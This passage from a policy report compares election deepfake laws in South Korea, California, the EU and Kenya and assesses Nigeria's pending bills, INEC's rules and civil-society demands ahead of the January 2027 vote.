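In South Korea, most enforcement has been requests to delete posts. The National Election Commission made 388 of them for the 2024 parliamentary election and 10,510 for the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Digital Today reported 10,319 for the 2026 elections with a week still to go. The increase doesn't show whether the ban worked, because the tools became cheaper and officials searched harder, with a 440-member team and a new detection program.

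South Korean police investigated 87 people over deepfakes in the 2026 elections and sent 26 of them to prosecutors, up from 26 investigated and 3 sent to prosecutors the year before (최, 2026, *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*). Those 87 were about 1 per cent of everyone the police investigated for election offences.

The known punishments are light. In December 2025, local election officials in South Korea fined two people 5 million won each, which MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes as the first enforcement case. A year later, a court in Ulsan fined a would-be candidate 2 million won for a video in which Time magazine appeared to have chosen him for its cover (이, 2026, *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*). He had posted the video in February, before the 90-day ban began, so he was charged under a separate provision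 that increases the punishment for spreading false information with a deepfake.

Two million won is only about $1,400, but he could have lost office over the fine if he had stayed in the race and won. A final fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence cancels the winner's victory, as 김 (2026) explains in *당선자만 138명…6·3지선 선거법 위반 혐의 1947명 ‘무더기 기소’*. Losing office may well frighten a candidate more than a short prison sentence. Such a rule is also dangerous under a government that prosecutes its critics, because a conviction over one minor post could remove an elected opponent.

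### California: two laws struck down

California passed two deepfake laws in 2024, and a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both in August 2025. One, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" election content in the 120 days before a vote. It applied to fakes of candidates, officials and the voting process when the distributor knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. According to Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), anyone who saw such material could sue for damages. Satirists could publish deepfakes if they labelled them.

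Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, and the satirical site Babylon Bee challenged California's parody labelling law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech. He found that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, and that the law both censored speech and compelled it by requiring a label, which would ruin many jokes, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). Mendez accepted that deepfakes arguably threaten elections, but wrote that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (The Washington Times, 2025).

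The second law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block or label election deepfakes. Mendez rejected it based on federal rules for online platforms and did not rule on free speech, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

Mendez had already blocked the disputed parts of AB 2839 in October 2024, about two weeks after it took effect, so there is no evidence of how they would have worked. His ruling is also a weak guide to what a Nigerian court would decide, because American law protects political speech more strongly than Nigeria's constitution does. But a Nigerian drafter could still learn from the provision that let any viewer sue, which would have allowed a politician's supporters to overwhelm a critic with lawsuits.

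### The European Union: labels

The EU doesn't ban political deepfakes, but since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI to make them to disclose that the content is artificial. Companies that build AI generators must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). In July the EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI until December 2027 but kept the August date for disclosing deepfakes, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

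The act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as people, so a fabricated picture of a rally needs a label. Satirists must also disclose their fakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Regulators can impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Compliance Hub.

Those fines could deter a company or a professional campaign firm. They matter much less to an anonymous forger, who won't label a fake that he wants people to believe. The labelling duty also exempts purely personal, non-professional use, which may cover a supporter who makes fakes at home.

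The duty is four months old, too new for anyone to have evaluated it. It came too late for Hungary's election in April 2026. The European Parliament had complained about unlabelled AI content before the vote. One AI video mocking the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, had more than 100,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). Nearly half of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing faces, which suggests that many viewers took it as a joke. Magyar's party still won 138 of the 199 seats, though nobody knows whether the video lost him votes.

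### Kenya: a false-news law used against a deepfake

Kenya's 2018 cybercrime law had two general offences of publishing false information but none specific to deepfakes. Citizen Digital's *Publishing false statements is not a crime* explains that section 22 covered false or misleading data that the publisher wanted people to treat as genuine, punishable by up to two years in prison. Section 23 covered false information that could cause panic or violence or damage a reputation, punishable by up to ten years. Either offence could also bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings.

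In November 2024 the authorities charged David Mokaya, a student, over an AI-generated image of President William Ruto's coffin. The charge was under section 22, according to The Standard's *What court ruling on fake news case means for free speech*. CPJ's *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026) reports that he was acquitted in February 2026, about 15 months later.

On 6 March the Court of Appeal struck down both sections in a case brought by the Bloggers Association of Kenya. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, the judges called them "akin to unguided missiles" and feared they would catch people who shared information without knowing it was false. Citizen Digital describes both offences as requiring a person to know the information is false, so the judges evidently didn't think the wording protected people well enough.

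The ruling doesn't bind Nigerian courts, but a defence lawyer could cite it because Kenya's section 22 resembles the forgery offence in Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act. No one has evaluated whether the Kenyan offences reduced false information while they were in force.

### The five laws compared

| | Alberta | South Korea | California (AB 2839) | European Union | Kenya (sections 22 and 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
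| Who or what it covers | Listed politicians and election officials | All realistic AI campaign material | Candidates, officials and the voting process | Any person, place or event | Any false information |
| When it applies | Always | 90 days before a vote, with labels required earlier | From 120 days before a vote | Always | Always |
| Intent required | None for makers, intent to mislead for sharers | A campaigning purpose | Knowledge or recklessness | None | Knowledge, but the judges found the limits unclear |
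| Exemptions | Consent | None during the ban | Labelled satire | Personal use, with lighter labels for satire | None for satire |
| Who enforces it | Election officials | Election commission, police and courts | People who sue | EU and national regulators | Police and prosecutors |
| Sanction | Fines and removal | Prison, fines and removal | Damages and court orders | Fines for failing to label | Prison and fines |
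| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Struck down | In force | Struck down |
| Evidence of effect | None | Enforcement figures only | None | None yet | Individual cases only |

### Prison, fines or removal?

A conviction usually comes too late to help the victim or the voters. The South Korean court punished the man behind the Time video ten months after he posted it and six months after the election. Removal can be much faster. In June 2026 Brazil's electoral court ordered the removal of an AI image that falsely linked presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro to a banker, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Image* (2026). The order came more than three months before the vote.

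Officials can misuse a removal power or make mistakes in applying it. In December 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that the election commission had unlawfully ordered the deletion of posts criticising media bias against female candidates, as Open Net Korea's *Victory for Free Speech* (2026) reports. The posts weren't deepfakes, but an agency could make similar mistakes about recordings. In Kenya, a 2025 amendment let a government committee disable websites and apps on suspicion. The High Court struck it down in July 2026, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026). Nigeria could reduce the risk by requiring a judge's order within a day or two of a complaint.

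Some material would stay online anyway. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that South Korean officials detected 251,379 illegal election posts of all kinds across four recent elections, and that 11,105 stayed up despite deletion requests. Foreign platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which Nigerians also use, had the worst record on removal. South Korea's election commission also struggles to identify fakes in closed chat groups, as INEC would on WhatsApp.

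Supporters of prison can fairly argue that a rich campaign might treat Alberta's fines as an advertising cost. Prison is also a reasonable punishment for extortion, sexual humiliation or provoking violence, but it is harder to justify for misleading voters. The modest fines in South Korea suggest that a maximum sentence of seven years may change little in ordinary cases.

In Taiwan, a man in his sixties posted AI-generated pictures of a Taipei mayoral candidate with a naked woman and drugs. Prosecutors treated this as aggravated defamation rather than using a special law, deferred the prosecution for two years and ordered him to attend ten legal education classes, according to 서울신문's *시장 후보가 나체 여성과 마약을?”…‘가짜 사진’ 퍼뜨린 60대男, 결국* (2026). That seems reasonable for posting a smear, though it would be far too lenient for blackmail.

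### Protecting leaders or protecting everyone

A short list of protected people keeps a law narrow, so election officials know whom it covers and most online speech is unaffected. Alberta's list can also be defended as protecting voters, since it covers only fakes likely to mislead them about the people they are choosing or the officials running the vote.

Deepfakes most often harm private citizens, who are not on such lists. Resemble AI, a company that sells voice generators and deepfake detection, recorded 1,722 deepfake incidents worldwide in 2025. Private citizens were the victims in 36 per cent and politicians in 26 per cent, according to *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a research paper for the parliament of New South Wales in Australia. The company relies on incidents that come to its attention, so it probably undercounts private victims more than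 famous ones.

An election law can fail to protect even the politicians it covers from pornographic deepfakes. Roth and Gotsis cite a finding that pornographic websites carried more than 35,000 instances of deepfake content depicting 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Many viewers know this material is fake, so a rule against misleading voters may not apply, even though the victim is still humiliated.

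A list of protected people modelled on Alberta's would also have missed the Nigerian fakes of Donald Trump and the invented newsreader in the cattle video. A rule that protected everyone would cover Trump, but the newsreader would be covered only if the rule also applied to invented people and events, as the EU's does.

### A temporary rule or a permanent one?

A time limit restricts less speech and lets officials concentrate on the weeks when a lie is hardest to correct. In March 2026, New South Wales created two offences that apply only from the formal start of an election until 6 p.m. on polling day. The maximum sentence is six months in prison. The offences will first be tested at the state's 2027 election.

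In Nigeria, a 90-day ban before the presidential election of 16 January 2027 would have begun on 18 October 2026. It would have covered the disputed crowd picture that a presidential aide posted in November, but not the fake Tinubu recording in May or any of the three fake videos of the Chief of Defence Staff. A fake video of a general announcing conscription is dangerous at any time, and so is sexual blackmail. A time limit therefore makes sense for rules about campaigning, but not for offences based on extortion or violence.

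### Fakes that flatter rulers

Some political deepfakes make a leader look better than he is. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* describes hundreds of fake clips promoting Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military ruler. They show pop stars and Trump endorsing him, and crowds supposedly bigger than the pope's. Meanwhile, his government has banned political parties, and the jihadist insurgency he promised to end has grown worse. The article doesn't measure whether the clips changed anyone's mind. According to the article, many of the posts come from outside Burkina Faso, so it is unclear how much his government produces.

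A law centred on protecting leaders would probably miss deepfakes that flatter them. Alberta exempts any deepfake whose subject agreed to it, so a minister could commission a video of himself rescuing children from a flood. California's law covered deepfakes of candidates only if they were likely to harm the candidate. Even if a law covers flattering deepfakes, enforcement often starts with a complaint, and a president is unlikely to complain about a video that makes him look good.

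Flattering fakes are not rare. Roth and Gotsis describe a study of about 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, which classed 11.6 per cent as potentially deceptive and damaging, and 10.1 per cent as potentially deceptive and flattering. Together these are only about 15 fakes, so the split is rough, but a law against damaging fakes alone would have missed nearly half of the potentially deceptive ones. The Time video in South Korea also flattered its subject, who posted it himself.

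Labels deal with this problem better than an offence based on harm. During an election period, New South Wales requires a label on realistic AI depictions of invented people, events and places, which would include an imaginary crowd. A president's admirers could still post such pictures if they labelled them as AI-made. The Institute for Security Studies warns that rulers can use disinformation laws against their critics, and a labelling rule enforced only by fines would give them less power to do so than a new crime would. To restrain the government's own side, the rule would also need an enforcer independent of the president, or a right for rival candidates to take unlabelled fakes to court.

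## Which of the coalition's demands have been taken up?

By early December 2026 the government had met none of the five demands in the form the coalition asked for. Officials have worked on detecting deepfakes, and police have made arrests, but much of this activity began before April 2026 and no report links any of it to the coalition. Searches for the group's name found no reply from the presidency, the National Assembly, INEC or the security agencies.

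| Demand | Position in early December 2026 | Link to the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Treat AI blackmail as cyber-terrorism | No announcement or bill found | None |
| Criminalise malicious deepfakes | No bill naming deepfakes found | None |
| Pay for detection and public awareness | Some work at INEC and the police | None known; INEC's AI division dates from 2025 |
| Make office holders improve their digital security | No directive found | None |
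| Investigate and prosecute offenders | Arrests, but no known conviction over a deepfake | None known; similar arrests came earlier |

### The cyber-terrorism label

The presidency could have adopted the terrorism label in late May, when the fake recording of President Tinubu went viral. His spokesman called for a prosecution, but there is no sign in the press reports that the authorities treated the recording as terrorism. The government may still have given the agencies a confidential directive.

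### The digital economy bill

The pending bill that covers AI most extensively is the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill. The communications ministry proposed it in 2024, mainly to give electronic contracts and signatures the same legal force as paper ones, according to ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It reached the Senate in July 2024, as Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as ‘historic opportunity’* reports, so the coalition's 2026 call can't have prompted it.

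The published text of the National Assembly of Nigeria's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) has a chapter on AI and defines AI systems broadly enough to include software that generates images. But neither that chapter nor the bill's definitions mention deepfakes, and the chapter does not require labels on synthetic content or create any crime.

Instead, the chapter places duties on "artificial intelligence agents", which here means the people and institutions that develop, operate or supply AI systems, not the software. They would have to assess risks, explain what their systems do, keep records and reduce the danger to people's privacy and wellbeing. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), a federal regulator, could order an offender to fix a violation, compensate the victim or hand over the profits. It could also impose a penalty of up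 to 10 million naira or 2 per cent of annual revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher.

These rules fit a company that sells voice-cloning software much better than a man who uses it to blackmail a governor. The blackmailer might count as an "agent" because he operates an AI system, but the duties mostly concern how a system is built and run. Another provision looks more useful to victims because it makes AI agents liable in court for damage caused by the use of their systems. The governor might therefore be able to sue the software company, which is easier to find than an anonymous forger and more likely to have money.

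Section 12, which is outside the AI chapter, matters most for deepfakes. It protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform would lose that protection if it didn't quickly remove material that it knew, or had been notified by NITDA, was being used to commit an unlawful act. That would give Facebook a strong reason to take down a fake confession. But the section sets no deadline in hours, and NITDA would not need a judge's approval to send a notice. A platform often can't tell whether a notice concerns a fake or a genuine recording that embarrasses a minister, and deleting the material would be safer for the company.

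The bill's text may have changed since it was published. The published version has about 60 pages, but in July 2026 the bill's sponsor, Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's committee on cybersecurity, described a 78-page document.

Salisu has also been too optimistic about the timetable. In November 2025, the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025) said the bill was due to go to the president that week. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Senate to pass digital economy bill for e-governance, amend cybercrime act*, Salisu said in June 2026 that it needed a few more weeks or months. In July he told an audience in Lagos it would be a few weeks. Ogundapo (2026) reported in *NASS Roundup* that the Senate then adjourned until September. Searches found no report that the bill has passed since.

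The bill's exact stage is hard to establish. The Senate gave it a second reading on 8 July 2025, according to Radio Nigeria Kaduna's *Senate passes 4 bills to second reading considers NCC budget other reports* (2025). Salisu says it is now at third reading, the last stage in a chamber, but Biometric Update reported in spring 2026 that it had completed only its first reading in the House of Representatives. The National Assembly's bill tracker gives no dates for the readings, so it doesn't settle the matter.

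### Other bills

Salisu also said in June that the Senate was amending the Cybercrimes Act. A deepfake offence would fit naturally there, but The Guardian Nigeria doesn't report any plan to add one. In July he said lawmakers had made changes to match the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. ThisDay took him to mean the digital economy bill, but he was probably talking about the Cybercrimes Act, which the National Assembly last amended in 2024. The convention includes an offence of sharing intimate images without consent, but it defines them as recordings of private moments, so the offence may not cover fabricated ones.

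A bill sponsored by Senator Ned Nwoko has been more controversial. It would amend the Nigeria Data Protection Act to require social media platforms and other organisations that handle personal data to open offices in Nigeria. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission could shut down any that failed to comply within 30 days, Leadership reports.

At a Senate hearing on 23 July, Nwoko argued that platforms earn a great deal from Nigerians without paying proper taxes or employing people locally. He also said a TikTok office would have helped security agencies track kidnappers in Oyo State who had reportedly communicated through the app. Most of those who submitted statements supported the bill, according to allAfrica. Its account of the hearing doesn't mention deepfakes.

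A local office might still help with deepfakes, because police could deliver a request for account records in Abuja instead of sending it abroad. But the company could keep the records in another country and refuse to release them without an order from a court there. SERAP, the rights group that challenged section 24, has threatened to sue if the bill passes. It objects that the commission could block a platform without going to a judge or trying a milder measure first, and that local employees would be exposed to retaliation. In a speech read for him at the hearing, Senate President Godswill Akpabio denied that the bill was meant to limit free expression. SERAP has the stronger argument, because a ban would punish millions of users for a company's decision not to open a local office, and the government has already suspended Twitter once.

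### Could a deepfake offence become law before the vote?

A new offence is very unlikely to be in force by 16 January. News searches found no bill that names deepfakes, although they may have missed one. Senators introduced 1,033 bills between June 2023 and 23 April 2026, of which the Senate passed 106, according to the National Assembly's website.

The National Assembly can pass laws quickly. In May 2024 it took about a week to pass a bill restoring the old national anthem, and Tinubu signed it at once. But the constitution gives a president 30 days to decide on a bill, so lawmakers can be sure of an answer before polling day only if they send him one by about 17 December. The ECOWAS protocol on democracy, a regional treaty, also bars substantial changes to electoral law in the six months before an election unless most political actors agree. This would be an obstacle to adding a deepfake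 offence to the Electoral Act, but it wouldn't stop lawmakers from amending the Cybercrimes Act.

The digital economy bill has a better chance, because the Senate has done most of its work on the bill. If it passed in time, platforms might remove some fakes faster, but its AI chapter would not make deepfakes a crime.

### INEC's rules for parties

The coalition asked for "executive measures" as well as legislation, and INEC can issue some rules without a new act. The constitution lets it regulate parties before, during and after campaigns. INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for Political Parties, 2026* (2026) uses that power to cover matters from membership registers to campaign donations. It requires campaigns to avoid abusive language and hate speech, and its definition of campaigning expressly includes internet advertising and social media. But its campaign rules don't address AI-generated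 content, so they don't require a party to label a synthetic crowd or promise not to clone an opponent's voice.

Adding a labelling duty to INEC's rules is probably the quickest legal change still available. It would be weak, since INEC can't create a crime by regulation and its rules don't bind anonymous forgers. But it could cover material that parties publish themselves, including flattering fakes.

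### Detection, awareness and personal data

INEC's AI division and the police's detection tools overlap with the third demand, but INEC approved its division 11 months before the press conference. More spending might not produce a working tool. An October article on allAfrica cites NITDA analysis suggesting that more than 56 per cent of government technology projects fall short of expectations because officials buy, design or carry them out badly.

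The data protection commission took the official step closest to the coalition's subject. It joined more than 60 foreign counterparts in endorsing the Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy, according to ITEdgeNews' *Fighting deepfakes and digital harm*. The statement concerns realistic AI images and videos of identifiable people, often made without their knowledge or consent. ITEdgeNews lists blackmail, sexual exploitation and fraud among the uses of such fakes.

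The commission had endorsed the statement by mid-April, before the coalition made its call. ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria takes new measures to regulate AI* notes that the international effort creates no binding rules, though it may help with cross-border investigations. That could matter when the forger or the platform is abroad.

### Security for office holders

Searches found no instruction to ministers or agency heads to adopt a system for verifying their statements. On 5 October NITDA warned organisations not to put sensitive data into public AI tools, but this guards against leaks, not impersonation.

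The digital economy bill would go further by requiring every public institution to have a security policy, train its staff and assess risks regularly. It would also confirm the legal standing of digital signatures. Ministries can already attach these signatures to official statements so that journalists can check where the statements came from.

### Investigations and prosecutions

Police activity comes closest to what the coalition wanted. Officers arrested Ifechukwu Dennis six weeks after the press conference over the fake Tinubu recording, and police in Abuja ordered an investigation into the altered video about Peter Obi. The timing doesn't show that the coalition influenced either decision. The DSS had arrested a TikTok user in July 2025 for falsely announcing the president's death, long before the coalition asked for a special campaign against deepfakes.

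There is also no public record of the general instruction to law enforcement that the coalition asked for. Arrests are a poor measure of success because no one is known to have been convicted over a political deepfake in Nigeria.

### The AI and Democracy Forum

The AI and Democracy Forum, which Yiaga Africa and its partners held in Abuja from 14 to 16 October 2026, offered a rival approach. INEC, journalists, technology companies and security institutions took part. Neither of the two press reports on the forum's outcome document mentions a request for new criminal offences or a cyber-terrorism label.

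The forum mainly asked INEC to publish an AI framework specifically for elections, listing each proposed use of AI, the risks, the sources of data, the safeguards and the duties of the companies supplying the technology, according to allAfrica (2026). The forum also wanted a public procedure for handling results, from the paper form completed at each polling station to the resolution of any discrepancies. Independent auditors would test the systems before the vote. If software flagged a voter as a duplicate or a result as suspicious, a person would have to investigate before anyone deleted the voter's record or rejected the result.

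These recommendations address the risk of mistakes by INEC's own AI, which the coalition ignored. A face-matching error could remove a genuine voter from the register, and a law against forgers would not prevent that.

The forum relied mostly on cooperation to address deepfakes. It urged platforms to label AI-generated political content, moderate posts in Nigerian languages and act quickly against impersonation. It asked parties to adopt an ethical code on AI and newsrooms to set up teams to examine suspicious recordings. It also warned that people could dismiss genuine evidence as synthetic, a problem that the reports of the coalition's press conference don't mention.

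Premium Times reported specific promises from participants INEC and Microsoft. INEC promised to finish its AI framework and adopt a binding rule on human oversight, though the report gives no deadline for either. It also proposed a joint group of editors, fact-checkers, civil society organisations and telecommunications companies to respond to election disinformation. Microsoft said it would load INEC's final list of candidates into its systems to help stop them from producing misleading images of the candidates. This might prevent some casual fakes of Tinubu, Atiku and Obi, but it would not protect INEC's chairman, who isn't a candidate, or stop a forger from using another company's software. It also covers only images, and several of Nigeria's most damaging fakes have been audio.

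The forum was more open than the coalition about who supported it. Premium Times lists the forum's supporters as the philanthropic organisations Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation, the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, Germany's development agency GIZ, and the companies Microsoft, Google and TikTok, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The companies' involvement calls for some caution, because they have an interest in voluntary commitments and would have to pay to comply with binding rules. Neither press report mentions a penalty for platforms that ignore the recommendations.

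The coalition's supporters could fairly object that the forum offered little to someone being blackmailed now. An ethical code won't deter an extortionist, and a newsroom can't expose a fake that the victim is too frightened to show anyone. But extortion is already a crime, while Nigeria has few rules on how INEC or the parties may use AI in an election. The forum's proposals also need less new legislation, which matters because the election is soon.

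Joash Amupitan, who is on the coalition's list, chairs INEC, the body responsible for the election. His public position is closer to the forum's. On 2 November he warned about disinformation but said AI "is not an enemy of democracy", Vanguard reported. He wants to use AI to register voters and plan the delivery of election materials.
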